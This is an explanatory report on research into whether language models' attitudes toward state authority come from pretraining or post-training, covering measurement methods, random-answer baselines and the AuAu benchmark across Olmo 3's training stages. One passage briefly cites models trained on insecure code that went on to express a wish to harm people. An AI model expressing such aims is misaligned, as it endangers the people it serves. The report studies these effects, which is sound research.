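# Whether language models' attitudes to state authority come from pretraining or preference tuning

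## What is being asked, and how is a language model trained?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Some of that text concerns the power of the state, such as whether a government may ban a march, whether citizens owe their leaders obedience, or whether one country's police deserve more trust than another's. A given model's answers to such questions often lean one way, and the direction differs between models. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, then train it further until it behaves as an assistant. The question is which of these two phases makes a model's answers lean the way they do.

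"Attitude" here means that lean, a pattern in outputs over many prompts. Researchers often start from the stance of a single answer. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) classify each answer's stance as support, neutral or oppose, then average over many answers on the same topic. This use of the word leaves open whether anything inside the model resembles a belief.

### One prompt, two kinds of output

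If someone types "May a government postpone elections in an emergency?" into a base model, which has gone through only the first phase, the model continues the text as it has learned to continue documents. It could reasonably produce a law student's essay with that title, four more exam questions, or an angry reply in a forum thread. A tuned model, which has also gone through the second phase, treats the question as a request and answers it, probably mentioning constitutional limits and giving arguments on both sides.

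In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 prompts to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. The base model continued "Donald Trump's presidency was" with an attack on Trump's environmental record, and "Medicare for All would" with an attack on the healthcare plan in the voice of its opponents. The tuned model produced a neutral summary both times. The two models gave much the same advice on how to cook a steak. The base model followed whatever the opening words suggested, so its political output had no single direction. This is one reason base models are hard to test.

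The second phase of training does not erase what the model learned in the first. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, a tuned Anthropic model, for a poem about cats, but left out the formatting that normally marks a chat. The model treated the request as a line in a programmer's notebook file and wrote the rest of the file instead of a poem.

### What each stage learns from, and who chooses it

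Most developers publish little about their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and the intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes unusually fully who makes which decisions in training a model.

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied 76% of them, academic documents about 14% and computer code about 7%. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together supplied 0.04%.

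Millions of people wrote that text, hardly any of them with a language model in mind. The developers shaped the training data by selecting from it. They kept English pages, dropped spam and adult sites, and used a classifier to score each page for quality. To set the proportions of different topics, they trained many tiny trial models on different mixtures and compared their scores on tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and question answering. Politics was one of 24 topics, and its share was set the same way. None of these criteria refers to political views, but they may still affect which views the model reads. The quality classifier was trained partly on chatbot conversations and a collection of plain-language explanations, and the best-scoring pages could appear up to seven times. Explanatory pages therefore make up a larger share of the training data than of the web, and rants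 presumably a smaller one.

Olmo 3's base model was then trained on another 100 billion tokens, in a step called midtraining. The team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in this data to prepare the model for post-training. A "base" model may therefore have already been trained on some assistant-like text. If it sounds like an assistant on a political question, that may have come from midtraining rather than the open web.

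Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers assemble prompts with example answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce each answer when given its prompt. The calculation is similar to that used in pretraining, but the dataset is far smaller and more deliberately chosen. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for this stage. About 302,000 of them draw on real conversations between people and a chatbot, and large blocks cover coding and using software tools.

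The example answers often come from other models. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, the team took many prompts from existing collections and used two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, to generate many of the answers. It then removed examples whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or too much of what Ettinger and colleagues call "Chinese political values". The second filter implies that the team expected political attitudes to pass from one model to another through example answers.

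Preference tuning trains a language model on rankings of candidate answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on curated answers (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with that second model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the second model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. Both methods discourage the language model from drifting far from its behavior before preference tuning.

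The Olmo 3 team built the preference data for Olmo 3 Think from two language models' answers, without human feedback on which was better. For each of 200,000 prompts, the team took the preferred answer from a large model (Qwen 3 32B) and the rejected one from a related model about a fiftieth of its size, relying on the gap in ability between them. Such data can teach a political attitude only where the two models differ on politics. The data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers directly, also include pairs that another language model judged.

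Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the last stage, if developers use it. It rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, such as code that passes its tests or the right answer to a sum. No program can check whether a government may postpone an election, so RLVR that relies entirely on such checks could shift political attitudes only as a side effect. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes RLVR as largely confined to formal settings. Olmo 3's version also uses a language model to score answers, because its roughly 100,000 prompts include general chat. Meta used no reinforcement learning for Llama 3.1. After pretraining, it ran several rounds of SFT, DPO and a procedure that generates several answers and keeps the best.

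Pretraining is a much larger phase than post-training. Training the larger Olmo 3 base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. This difference is weak evidence of which phase sets an attitude, because a small set of examples that consistently express one view can outweigh a vast body of text that expresses many.

People often say "preference tuning" or "RLHF" when they mean everything that happens after pretraining. Tam, for instance, describes the difference between Llama's base model and its tuned version as preference-based alignment, although the recipe in the same passage includes SFT. Comparing the two models measures the combined effect of all the post-training stages, so it can't show which stage caused a difference. From here on, "preference tuning" means training on comparisons between responses, and "post-training" means everything after pretraining.

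### Four things called an attitude to state authority

Studies of models and state power measure at least four different things, and a result about one need not carry over to the others.

Some studies measure agreement with authoritarian statements. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) gave 17 models the items from 15 questionnaires designed for people. One item states that the country needs law and order rather than more civil rights. Authoritarianism here combines submission to authority, support for harm that authorities approve, and strong attachment to convention. The authoritarian response rate is the share of answers that express it.

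Favour towards a particular government is distinct from authoritarianism. A model shows it when it describes one state, its leaders or its actions more kindly than a stated comparison. Earlier researchers had models rate world leaders, but Einwiller and colleagues object that such ratings capture associations with political figures rather than authoritarian behaviour. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure authoritarianism, but favour is worth measuring in its own right, since a model could praise one strongman and still reject every item on the questionnaire.

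A model's answers may also accept limits on rights in particular cases while rejecting them in principle. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) had a model write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and translated them into seven other languages. In one scenario, officials make people in shelters wear tracking wristbands and search their devices after a hurricane. Eleven models' answers were scored from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). For severe restrictions, acceptance rose when the scenario included a declared emergency, and rose more for natural disasters than for civil unrest.

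A model's attitude to state authority can also show in whether it refuses requests that a state would want refused. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tests this with closely matched requests. One asks for help with a peaceful, lawful assembly in Hefei and Qingdao to protest how the Chinese government selects leaders. The other moves the assembly to Clinton and Harborside and names no country. If a model declines the first and helps with the second, it is responding to the state concerned rather than to assemblies in general.

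These can differ within one model, as the postponed election shows. The model might reject the statement that strong leaders should not have to face voters, but accept a postponement after an earthquake, describe one country's postponement as prudent and another's as a power grab, and decline to draft a leaflet against either postponement.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Testing only finished models cannot show where their attitudes to state authority come from. Samway and colleagues found that models were more accepting of limits on rights in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Perhaps people write differently about the state in those languages, and models learned this during pretraining. Or perhaps developers do most of their post-training in English, and its effects carry over poorly to other languages. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and the study does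 not establish whether training data or alignment procedures are responsible.

The simplest account is that a model's attitude to state authority comes from pretraining. The pretraining text contains more of one view than another, or presents one more persuasively, and the model reproduces that balance. On this account, post-training changes the model's tone and format but leaves the attitude mostly unchanged.

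If post-training installs the attitude, the model learns it from the example answers and preferred answers, which reflect the attitudes of the people or models that produced them. In that case, what the base model would have written hardly matters.

A third account combines the first two, holding that pretraining supplies a range of attitudes and post-training selects among them. Predicting the next word of a speech or a quarrel requires some model of the speaker, so pretraining teaches a language model to produce many voices, or personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects and refines one such persona, the assistant. For example, a base model can write as a cautious civil servant or as a street protester. Training for helpfulness and good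 manners may favour the civil servant's voice, and the model would then also express the civil servant's views on public order. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* adds that the assistant may combine fragments of many speakers and have values that no developer intended.

There is some evidence that the assistant character predates post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studies the internal activity associated with this character, and Marks and colleagues point out that the same pattern exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Models can also still adopt other characters after tuning. When Samway and colleagues told Google's Gemma 3 27B to act as a staunch defender of government authority, its average score rose from 2.27 to nearly 5. Claude Sonnet 4's score barely changed under the same instruction, so some developers evidently fix the character more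 firmly than others.

The three accounts predict different results from three kinds of test.

| Explanation | Base model under many different prompts | Same base model, different post-training | Same post-training, different pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Leans the same way as the tuned model | Lean mostly survives | Lean changes |
| Installed | No such lean, or another one | Lean follows the new example answers | Lean stays much the same |
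| Selected | Produces the attitude and its opposite, depending on the prompt | Lean can change even if the new data contain no politics | Lean changes if the new text alters the available voices |

The easiest comparison for researchers to make, between a base model and its tuned version, fills in only the first column. A large gap between the two models is evidence against inheritance, but it doesn't show whether installation or selection is responsible. To distinguish those, researchers have to examine the post-training data. Installation requires that data to contain political answers, or at least answers close to politics, while selection can happen without them. Marks and colleagues cite precedents for such indirect effects, in which models trained to write insecure computer code went on to express a wish to harm people.

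Post-training also probably does more than select a character. In one test by Marks and colleagues, a user says they will give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability puzzle if a coin lands heads and ask for help with a mass poisoning if it lands tails. The text breaks off just before the result, while the user is still speaking. The tuned model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across variants of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. If post-training had only selected a character, the assistant's preferences should not have affected what the model wrote as the user.

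The four attitudes may have different explanations. A base model continuing a document has little occasion to refuse, so refusals seem likely to come from preference tuning. Favour towards a government could depend more on how much flattering news about it the pretraining text contains.

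## How can a base model's political attitudes be measured?

To compare a base model's political leanings with those of its tuned version, researchers first need it to answer political questions, but a base model may continue a questionnaire with more questions instead. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it agreed that innocent people need not fear state security measures, and ended the prompt with "Your response:" to invite a yes or a no. The tuned version answered "no" to one wording and "yes" to a paraphrase, while the base version's most likely continuation was neither "yes" nor "no".

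### Getting answers from a model that continues text

One workaround is to replace the question with a sentence stem for the model to complete, as Tam did with "Medicare for All would". A stem such as "The decision to postpone the election was" suits a base model because almost any continuation will describe the decision. But the stem doesn't specify who is speaking, and a small change of wording can make a different speaker more likely, so a single stem is weak evidence of the model's attitudes.

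Researchers can also keep the question and add a cue, such as "Response:" or "I select the answer:", so that an answer is the natural continuation. Cues help only somewhat. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) wrote their prompts for continuation and still found that base models leaned only weakly in any direction.

Haller and colleagues placed 60 answered questions before the one they wanted to test, which made "yes" or "no" the obvious continuation. The answers came from 192 members of the Swiss parliament who had filled in a voting-advice questionnaire, and the model had to predict how each of them would answer the last item. If 45% of the politicians agreed with that item and the model gave "yes" an average probability of 57%, its bias would be +12 points. This method suits a model that can write in many voices,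 but it measures the model's error about a known population, which is not quite the same as an attitude of its own. It also doesn't always work, as the base version of OLMo 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, predicted "no" all 1,222 times, whatever the question. On the state-security item alone, those answers would have looked like distrust of the state.

Another option is to let the model write freely and have a second model judge the text. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, gave 11 models 89 political statements, each in 30 versions, and trained a classifier to label the replies as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. Some versions reversed the statement. For example, one item praises strong leaders who can ignore parliament and elections, and its reversal praises leaders who answer to both. A model that agrees with both versions has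 shown no political preference. The base models' results depended heavily on the instruction. Llama 2 7B scored as moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when the prompt used the words "please respond". The team also discarded every reply that the classifier could not label with high confidence, about a third of the total. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the only base-model outputs left are those that happen to resemble opinions.

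### Log-odds, and how much probability lies behind them

Researchers can measure a base model's attitudes from its probabilities, without interpreting any text. They label two options A and B, end the prompt where the letter should come, and record the probability the model gives each letter. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, using short scenarios about two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has strayed into its airspace. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably.

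They reported the results in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

log-odds = ln(P(A) / P(B))

Log-odds of zero mean that the model gives A and B equal probability. At +1, A is about 2.7 times as likely as B (73% against 27%), and at +3 it is about 20 times as likely (95% against 5%). Negative values mean that B is more likely by the same ratios.

The ratio of two answers' probabilities doesn't show how large those probabilities are. Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 give log-odds of 1.1, and so do 0.0003 and 0.0001, even though a model with the second pair would almost always write something else. Bladon and Bent therefore also report the share of probability that falls on the permitted answers. For six of their seven base models it was at least 99%, presumably because lettered multiple-choice questions are common in web text. For the base version of Mistral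 7B it was 0.04%, so its log-odds compare answers it would hardly ever give.

Tuned models can fail this check too. The chat version of GLM 4, a Chinese model, put nearly all its probability on a line break, because it begins its answers on a new line. When Bladon and Bent supplied the line break, the share on A and B rose above 90%. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compares ways to obtain survey answers from language models. It mentions a similar possible fix for models that open with words such as "My answer is", which is to supply a fixed opening and read the probabilities after it. Einwiller and colleagues cite that paper's recommendations as their reason for not pursuing methods based on token probabilities.

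Some methods produce an answer even when the model gives the permitted options little probability. *QSTN* (2025), a software toolkit for giving questionnaires to language models, can block every other output. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) rescaled the probabilities of the permitted answers to add up to one. With either procedure, researchers can't tell from the final answers that the original probabilities were low.

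Even a high share doesn't show that the model responded to the content, since it may favour option A whatever the answer is. Researchers check for this by reversing the order of the answers. Suppose the log-odds in favour of France are +1.5 when France is option A and −0.9 when it is option B. The average, +0.3, is the preference for France, and the remaining 1.2 in each direction is the preference for option A.

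Bladon and Bent also reversed the question, asking which country acted less justifiably. A model that favours France should now choose the other country. If it still chooses France, it may be responding to the name rather than judging the event. Only 31 of 79 scenarios passed their test, which required the preference to reverse in at least 70% of model-language combinations. When they lowered the threshold to 50%, 75 scenarios passed and the overall direction of the results did not change.

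### Why random answers look moderate

Suppose a questionnaire has 20 agree/disagree statements about state power. An authoritarian would agree with ten and reject the other ten. Each authoritarian answer counts as +1, each anti-authoritarian answer counts as −1, and the score is the average. A model with moderate views accepts mild measures, such as closing a street during a riot, and rejects harsh ones, such as banning a party. It gives ten authoritarian answers and ten anti-authoritarian answers, so it scores 0.

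A model that answers at random also scores 0 on average, and on about 74% of single runs it lands between −0.2 and +0.2. A model that agrees with everything scores exactly 0, because half the statements point each way. Three further measurements separate these models:

| Model | Score | Same answer in two runs | Variance across items after averaging ten runs | Answer changes when the statement is reversed |
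|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate views | 0 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 | 20 of 20 |
| Random answers | About 0 | About 10 of 20 | About 0.1 | About 10 of 20 |
| Agrees with everything | 0 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 | 0 of 20 |

The variance column distinguishes the moderate model from the random one because averaging cancels noise. Over ten runs, the moderate model's average on each item stays at +1 or −1, while the random model's averages approach 0. Reversed statements are still necessary because the model that agrees with everything passes all the other checks.

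Repeated runs are informative only if the model samples its answers. If researchers always take the most likely token, a model that gives one answer a 51% probability and the other 49% will produce the first answer every time. Debevc and colleagues found that this setting makes models look more consistent than they are, because their uncertainty still shows up as sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

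Variance can also mislead if researchers compute it from one answer per item. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) scored each answer to a US voter survey as +1 or −1 and found three base models at least as inconsistent as the median voter, whose variance was 0.79. The variance of such answers is one minus the square of the average score, so any model near the centre has a variance close to 1, as would a model that answered at random.

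Their order check is better evidence. They ran each model five times with "Support" listed first and five times with "Oppose" first, then compared its most common answers between the two orders. The three base models' answers mostly stayed the same, with agreement above 0.85. A fourth, the base version of Mistral Nemo, picked whichever option came first on every item, and they excluded it.

A model that answers without regard to the statements doesn't always score at the centre. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz with 62 statements, scores respondents from −10 to +10 on an economic axis and on a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed its scoring and found that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores +4.36 towards authoritarianism. On the closed questionnaires that Einwiller and colleagues used, random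 answering gives an authoritarian response rate of 44.7%.

Debevc and colleagues tested only tuned models, but their results show how moderate answers differ from random ones. They counted how often a model's answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction that earlier studies had reported, with 50% expected by chance. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored 50% on both axes, so its position near the centre reflects no detectable view. Gemma 3 27B scored about 70%. When told to answer as a centrist, it gave milder answers on economic items, choosing the strongest options 21% of the time instead of 61%. These answers were not random, since 64% of them still pointed in the same direction.

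### Rozado's inconclusive base scores

This problem undermined an early comparison of base and tuned models. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 tuned models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series. Most tests placed the tuned models left of centre and the base models near the centre. But the base models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of a simulated "fake model" that chose its answers at random, so they are weak evidence that pretraining gave the models no political lean.

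Even with cues that asked for a choice, about 42% of the base models' responses were unusable, compared with 11% of the tuned models'. Rozado used a language model to match responses to the permitted answers and checked a sample by hand. In that sample, the manual and automated matches agreed for 93% of the tuned models' responses but only 56% of the base models'. Rozado therefore called the base results inconclusive. The tuned models' lean could still have come from pretraining and become visible only once they had learned to answer questions.

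Later researchers addressed different parts of the problem. Haller and colleagues used answered examples, which make usable responses more likely, and Bladon and Bent's probability share shows when a score is based on almost nothing. Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers for each of 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They wrote each statement in six forms, including paraphrases, a negation and a reversal, combined each form with 12 different instructions, and sampled each resulting prompt 30 times.

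Varying the wording across many prompts reduces the influence of any one phrasing, but if a base model answers at random, averaging 2,160 answers only brings the score closer to zero. A consistent lean across all those prompts is much stronger evidence than a score near the centre, so these tests are better at detecting a base model's preference than at showing that it has none.

### What forced choice leaves out

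Most of these methods force a choice, which rules out the qualified answer a careful respondent might give. Asked whether a government may postpone an election, a model might write that it may do so briefly, under existing law, with a court's approval. If the model has to choose between yes and no, it might put 52% of its probability on yes and 48% on no. That gives log-odds of 0.08, close to what indifference or confusion would produce. If the researcher keeps only the most likely answer, the same split counts as full support.

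Forced choice can also produce positions that a model would otherwise decline to take. Aldahoul and colleagues normally told models to pretend to be a US voter and answer with a single word. When they asked for an answer "as an LLM" instead, several models refused to take a side. This especially affects comparisons between base and tuned models, because post-training often teaches a model to give balanced answers or to decline. A forced-choice test hides that change and records whatever preference remains.

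Unlike closed questions, open questions let a model give a balanced answer. Einwiller and colleagues also found that open answers predicted authoritarian replies to realistic requests better than closed answers did. But a score of zero is still ambiguous. Faulborn and colleagues compute agreement minus disagreement separately for left-wing and right-wing statements, then take half the difference. A model therefore scores zero if it answers every statement neutrally or if it agrees with every statement. Researchers have to look at the separate counts to tell these cases apart.

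A reliable change in a score may not reflect a political change, either. For *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) further trained four already tuned models on four political and four politically neutral datasets. Both kinds of data often shifted the models' scores significantly, and the political data did so no more consistently than the neutral data. The scores can't show whether the extra training indirectly altered the models' attitudes or only changed how they respond to the questionnaire.

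### When a "base" model has already seen instructions

All these comparisons assume that the base model has had no training as an assistant, but a model labeled "base" may have had some. Olmo 3's midtraining included instruction data, and Ceron and colleagues tested the version released after midtraining. Most developers disclose too little for anyone to check whether they also used instruction data before releasing their base models.

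If a base model's training included instruction data with a political lean, the model will already have moved towards its tuned version. The smaller gap between the two may lead researchers to attribute an attitude to pretraining when it came from assistant-style examples. When developers publish intermediate versions, as the Olmo team does, researchers can test one that hasn't yet been trained on the instruction data.

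GLM 4's base version may already have been trained on instruction-style data. Bladon and Bent measured how unevenly each model favoured different countries. The spread was 19.9 percentage points for GLM 4's base version and 2.4 to 8.9 for the other six. Post-training narrowed GLM 4's spread to 3.8 points but widened every other family's. This could mean that pretraining created strong preferences in GLM 4 and post-training removed them. If the base version had already been trained on instruction-style data, however, the comparison is between an earlier and a later stage of assistant training. Bladon and Bent couldn't settle this from the public release, so they excluded GLM 4 from their general claim about base models.

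Even with a clean base model, a score near zero may mean that the model has no preference, or that it has one that the test did not elicit. Bladon and Bent point out that they measured a strong preference in the tuned version of one model whose base version scored near zero, so their test can detect preferences in that family. However, this only shows that the test works on a model trained to answer questions, which the base version is not, and they accept that the test may have missed preferences in base models.

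## Are tuned models more authoritarian than their base models?

Tuned models mostly reject authoritarian statements, though less firmly in some languages than in others. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025) gave eight tuned models from American, Chinese and French developers the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire that measures authoritarian tendencies. The models rated 30 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In English, their average ratings ranged from 1.89 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.79 for Llama 4 Maverick. These were all well below both the midpoint of 3.5 and the average of about 3.84 for people in the 1950s.

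All eight models scored higher in Mandarin, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Ministral 8B. Llama 4 Maverick's average rose to 3.86, the only average above the midpoint. Claude's rating rose from 2.67 to 4.00 for the statement that young people most need strict discipline and the will to fight for family and country. However, agreeing with any of the F-scale examples in the study counts as authoritarian, so a model that simply agrees more readily in Mandarin would also score higher.

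The same team asked the models 39 approval questions about the leaders of 197 countries, such as whether a leader keeps promises, and scored the answers from −1 to +1. In English, every model rated democratic leaders above authoritarian ones on average. In Mandarin, the gap was smaller for six of the eight models. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, gave democratic leaders an average of 0.20 in both languages, but its average for authoritarian leaders rose from 0.02 in English to 0.15 in Mandarin.

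When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked language models for role models of 222 nationalities, 38% of the names in English were political figures, and 36% of those figures were authoritarian. In Mandarin the shares were 45% and 42%. These answers are weaker evidence of approval, because "role model" can simply mean someone prominent. In a sample of 20 countries, a definition that stressed positive qualities cut DeepSeek V3's authoritarian share from 33% to 19% in English and from 63% to 35% in Mandarin, but Llama 4 Maverick's share changed by only a few points. The "authoritarian" label is also broad, because the judge model was told to apply it to any government without multiparty elections, which would include rulers from before such elections existed.

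In Samway and colleagues' human-rights scenarios, the models' answers depended on the kind of right as well as the language. All eleven tuned models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. But two of the three rights that models most readily limited, property and freedom of movement, belong to the civil and political group. The models most firmly protected rights such as freedom from torture and the presumption of innocence.

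The results also depended on how the models answered. Four people rated 20 of the scenarios for comparison. None of the eleven models differed significantly from these people when choosing a number from 1 to 5, but nine did when writing a paragraph, and most of those nine accepted restrictions more often than the people had.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that English training data emphasise democratic ideas, while Mandarin outputs may reflect state-aligned text or translation effects. State-aligned Chinese text can't fully explain such differences, because Samway and colleagues found a similar rise in Hindi. Neither team compared tuned models with their base versions.

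### How AuAu tests for authoritarianism

Einwiller and colleagues compared tuned and base versions of one model, Olmo 3 7B. The 17 models in AuAu are 14 finished models, including Olmo 3 7B, and three earlier versions of it. They gave each model four tests, ranging from abstract statements to ordinary writing requests.

In the closed test, the model reads 354 statements from the 15 questionnaires and picks a level of agreement for each, ten times. Some questionnaires measure personality traits or fears that often accompany authoritarianism, rather than attitudes to authority, so agreeing that "I don't like change" or that society needs to be made safer for ordinary people also counts as authoritarian. Einwiller and colleagues expect a non-authoritarian respondent to score near zero. That seems too strict, since many committed democrats would like a safer society.

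The open test uses the same statements but has the model write out its reasoning about each one. Three judge models, from American, Chinese and Emirati developers, then assess whether the text agrees with the statement. An answer counts as authoritarian only if all three classify it that way.

For the third test, the team wrote 120 short scenarios with AI assistance. In one, looting breaks out after a natural disaster, and the mayor proposes a mandatory six months in jail for anyone caught. The model chooses among five responses, from strict enforcement to rejecting punishment altogether. Two of the five count as authoritarian in each scenario, so a model that chose at random would score 40%.

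The last test has 1,000 realistic writing requests on political topics, such as a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics. None asks for a particular viewpoint. A fourth judge, which the team trained on responses it had labelled by hand, checks each text for the three components of authoritarianism: aggression, submission and conventionalism. A text counts as authoritarian if it expresses any of these without enough criticism.

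The rates fall sharply as the tests become more realistic. The 14 finished models gave authoritarian answers to 18–53% of the closed items, but to only 0.5–7.7% of the realistic requests. This may be because ordinary requests offer few openings for authoritarian views, so the team looked separately at requests on riskier topics, such as corporal punishment and racism. They found no consistent increase in authoritarian answers across models.

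The mix of components also differs between tests. In the vignettes, the finished models chose aggressive responses 28% to 55% of the time and submissive ones at most 18% of the time. In the realistic texts, submission was the most common component and aggression was rare. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that tuning teaches models to avoid aggression in familiar settings, and that the vignettes are unlike the situations seen in tuning. They add that a helpful assistant may be more inclined to defer to authority.

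### Country of origin predicts little

In AuAu, models from authoritarian states did not give more authoritarian answers, as they might have if pretraining text or developers' preferences carried a country's politics into its models.

| Developer's home | Finished models | Closed questionnaires | Realistic requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | 24.3–25.9% | 3.4–4.3% |
| European Union | 2 | 31.5–40.8% | 2.7–4.6% |
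| Russia | 4 | 32.6–38.2% | 1.0–5.2% |
| United States | 6 | 18.1–52.9% | 0.5–7.7% |

Two American models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, had the highest and lowest rates on realistic requests. The two Chinese models had lower closed scores than either European model. Part of the European result may be noise, because the 95% confidence interval for EuroLLM 9B (36.0% to 45.4%) includes the 44.7% that random answers would give.

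This is evidence against a large effect of a model's country of origin when prompts are in English, the only language AuAu uses. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' results suggest that Mandarin prompts might have led to a different outcome. The sample is also small, and the groups differ in model size as well as nationality. Einwiller and colleagues cite earlier work by Buyl and colleagues, which found that models from authoritarian countries express more authoritarian opinions.

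### One model at four stages of training

The Allen Institute released Olmo 3 7B at several stages of training, so Einwiller and colleagues could test the base model and the versions after SFT, preference tuning (DPO) and RLVR. The table shows the authoritarian response rate at each stage, in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Test | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR (final) | Random answers |
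|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed questionnaires | 43.1 (38.2–48.2) | 51.3 (47.1–55.3) | 51.6 (48.5–54.2) | 52.9 (50.1–55.5) | 44.7 |
| Open answers | 24.8 (11.2–48.3) | 42.9 (26.6–88.6) | 34.3 (20.6–66.0) | 30.6 (18.6–62.7) | – |
| Vignettes | 33.4 (15.7–52.8) | 26.7 (22.2–31.5) | 24.2 (21.3–27.2) | 24.9 (22.5–27.5) | 40.0 |
| Realistic requests | 2.5 (1.2–5.2) | 1.2 (0.4–2.7) | 1.5 (0.6–3.3) | 1.4 (0.5–3.0) | – |

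Whether tuning makes the model more authoritarian depends on the test. On the closed questionnaires it did, and the final version's interval lies entirely above the base model's. In the vignettes and the realistic requests, the rate of authoritarian responses fell. In the open answers, the rate rose after SFT and then fell most of the way back to the base model's level.

The largest change in all four tests came with SFT. Preference tuning and RLVR together moved the closed score by 1.6 points, the vignettes by 1.8 and the realistic requests by 0.2. They lowered the open-answer rate by 12 points, but the intervals are too wide to show that the fall is real. So if tuning changed this model's attitudes to authority, there is little sign that preference tuning was responsible.

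### Why the closed scores are hard to interpret

The rise in closed scores is the only clear difference between the base model and the final one, but it's doubtful that it reflects a change in attitude. The base model's score of 43.1% is close to what random answers would give. When it answered the same statement ten times, it gave its most common answer 48% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the final model. But the base model's answers were not purely random. On the one questionnaire with only two possible answers, it gave its most common answer 75% of the time, while random choice would give about 62%.

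The prompt may also have lowered the base model's score. It includes one solved example, about football, whose answer is the neutral option. The base model may have repeated that answer, which does not count as authoritarian.

The final model answered consistently and scored above the random level, so its 52.9% needs another explanation, which may be a tendency to agree with whatever it reads. Four of the 15 questionnaires contain no reversed statements, so a model that agreed with everything would score 100% on those. If the other eleven are roughly balanced, it would score about 50% on them, for an overall average of around 63%. Training a model to be agreeable could therefore raise its closed score without making it more authoritarian.

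AuAu's reliability figures fit this explanation. For each questionnaire, Einwiller and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to the statements rise and fall together. All four questionnaires without reversed statements scored above 0.8, but only two of the other eleven did. This gap would be expected if models differ partly in how readily they agree with anything.

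The gap between closed and open answers is most striking for aggression. On the questionnaires that measure the three components separately, the final Olmo model gave authoritarian answers to 60% of the aggression items when it had to pick an option immediately. When it reasoned in writing first, the estimated rate was zero, with an interval reaching 13.6%. Since the model and the statements were the same, at least one of the two tests is a poor guide to the model's view of aggression.

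Einwiller and colleagues checked which tests predict what models write for users. Across the 14 finished models, they correlated each test's scores with the rates on realistic requests, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship:

| Test | Median correlation with realistic requests | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Open answers | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |
| Vignettes | 0.56 | −0.05 to 0.86 |
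| Closed questionnaires | 0.01 | −0.47 to 0.61 |

When the team reversed the order of the options, the models' new closed scores correlated at 0.93 with the old ones, so the scores do measure something repeatable. But a high closed score did not predict how often a model would write authoritarian text, so Olmo's rise of almost ten points is not a reason to expect more authoritarian behaviour from the tuned model.

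Even the open test is only a rough guide, because with 14 models the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to very strong. When the team used all three other tests together to predict the realistic rates, the typical error was 1.3 percentage points, which is large when most models' rates lie between 1% and 5%.

### How the judges' mistakes widen the intervals

Open answers predict behaviour best, but their intervals are so wide that they barely help in comparing the stages. The intervals are wide mainly because the judges miss most authoritarian answers. Einwiller and colleagues estimate that the three judges together flag only 38% of authoritarian answers (the true positive rate, or TPR) and wrongly flag 3% of the others (the false positive rate, or FPR).

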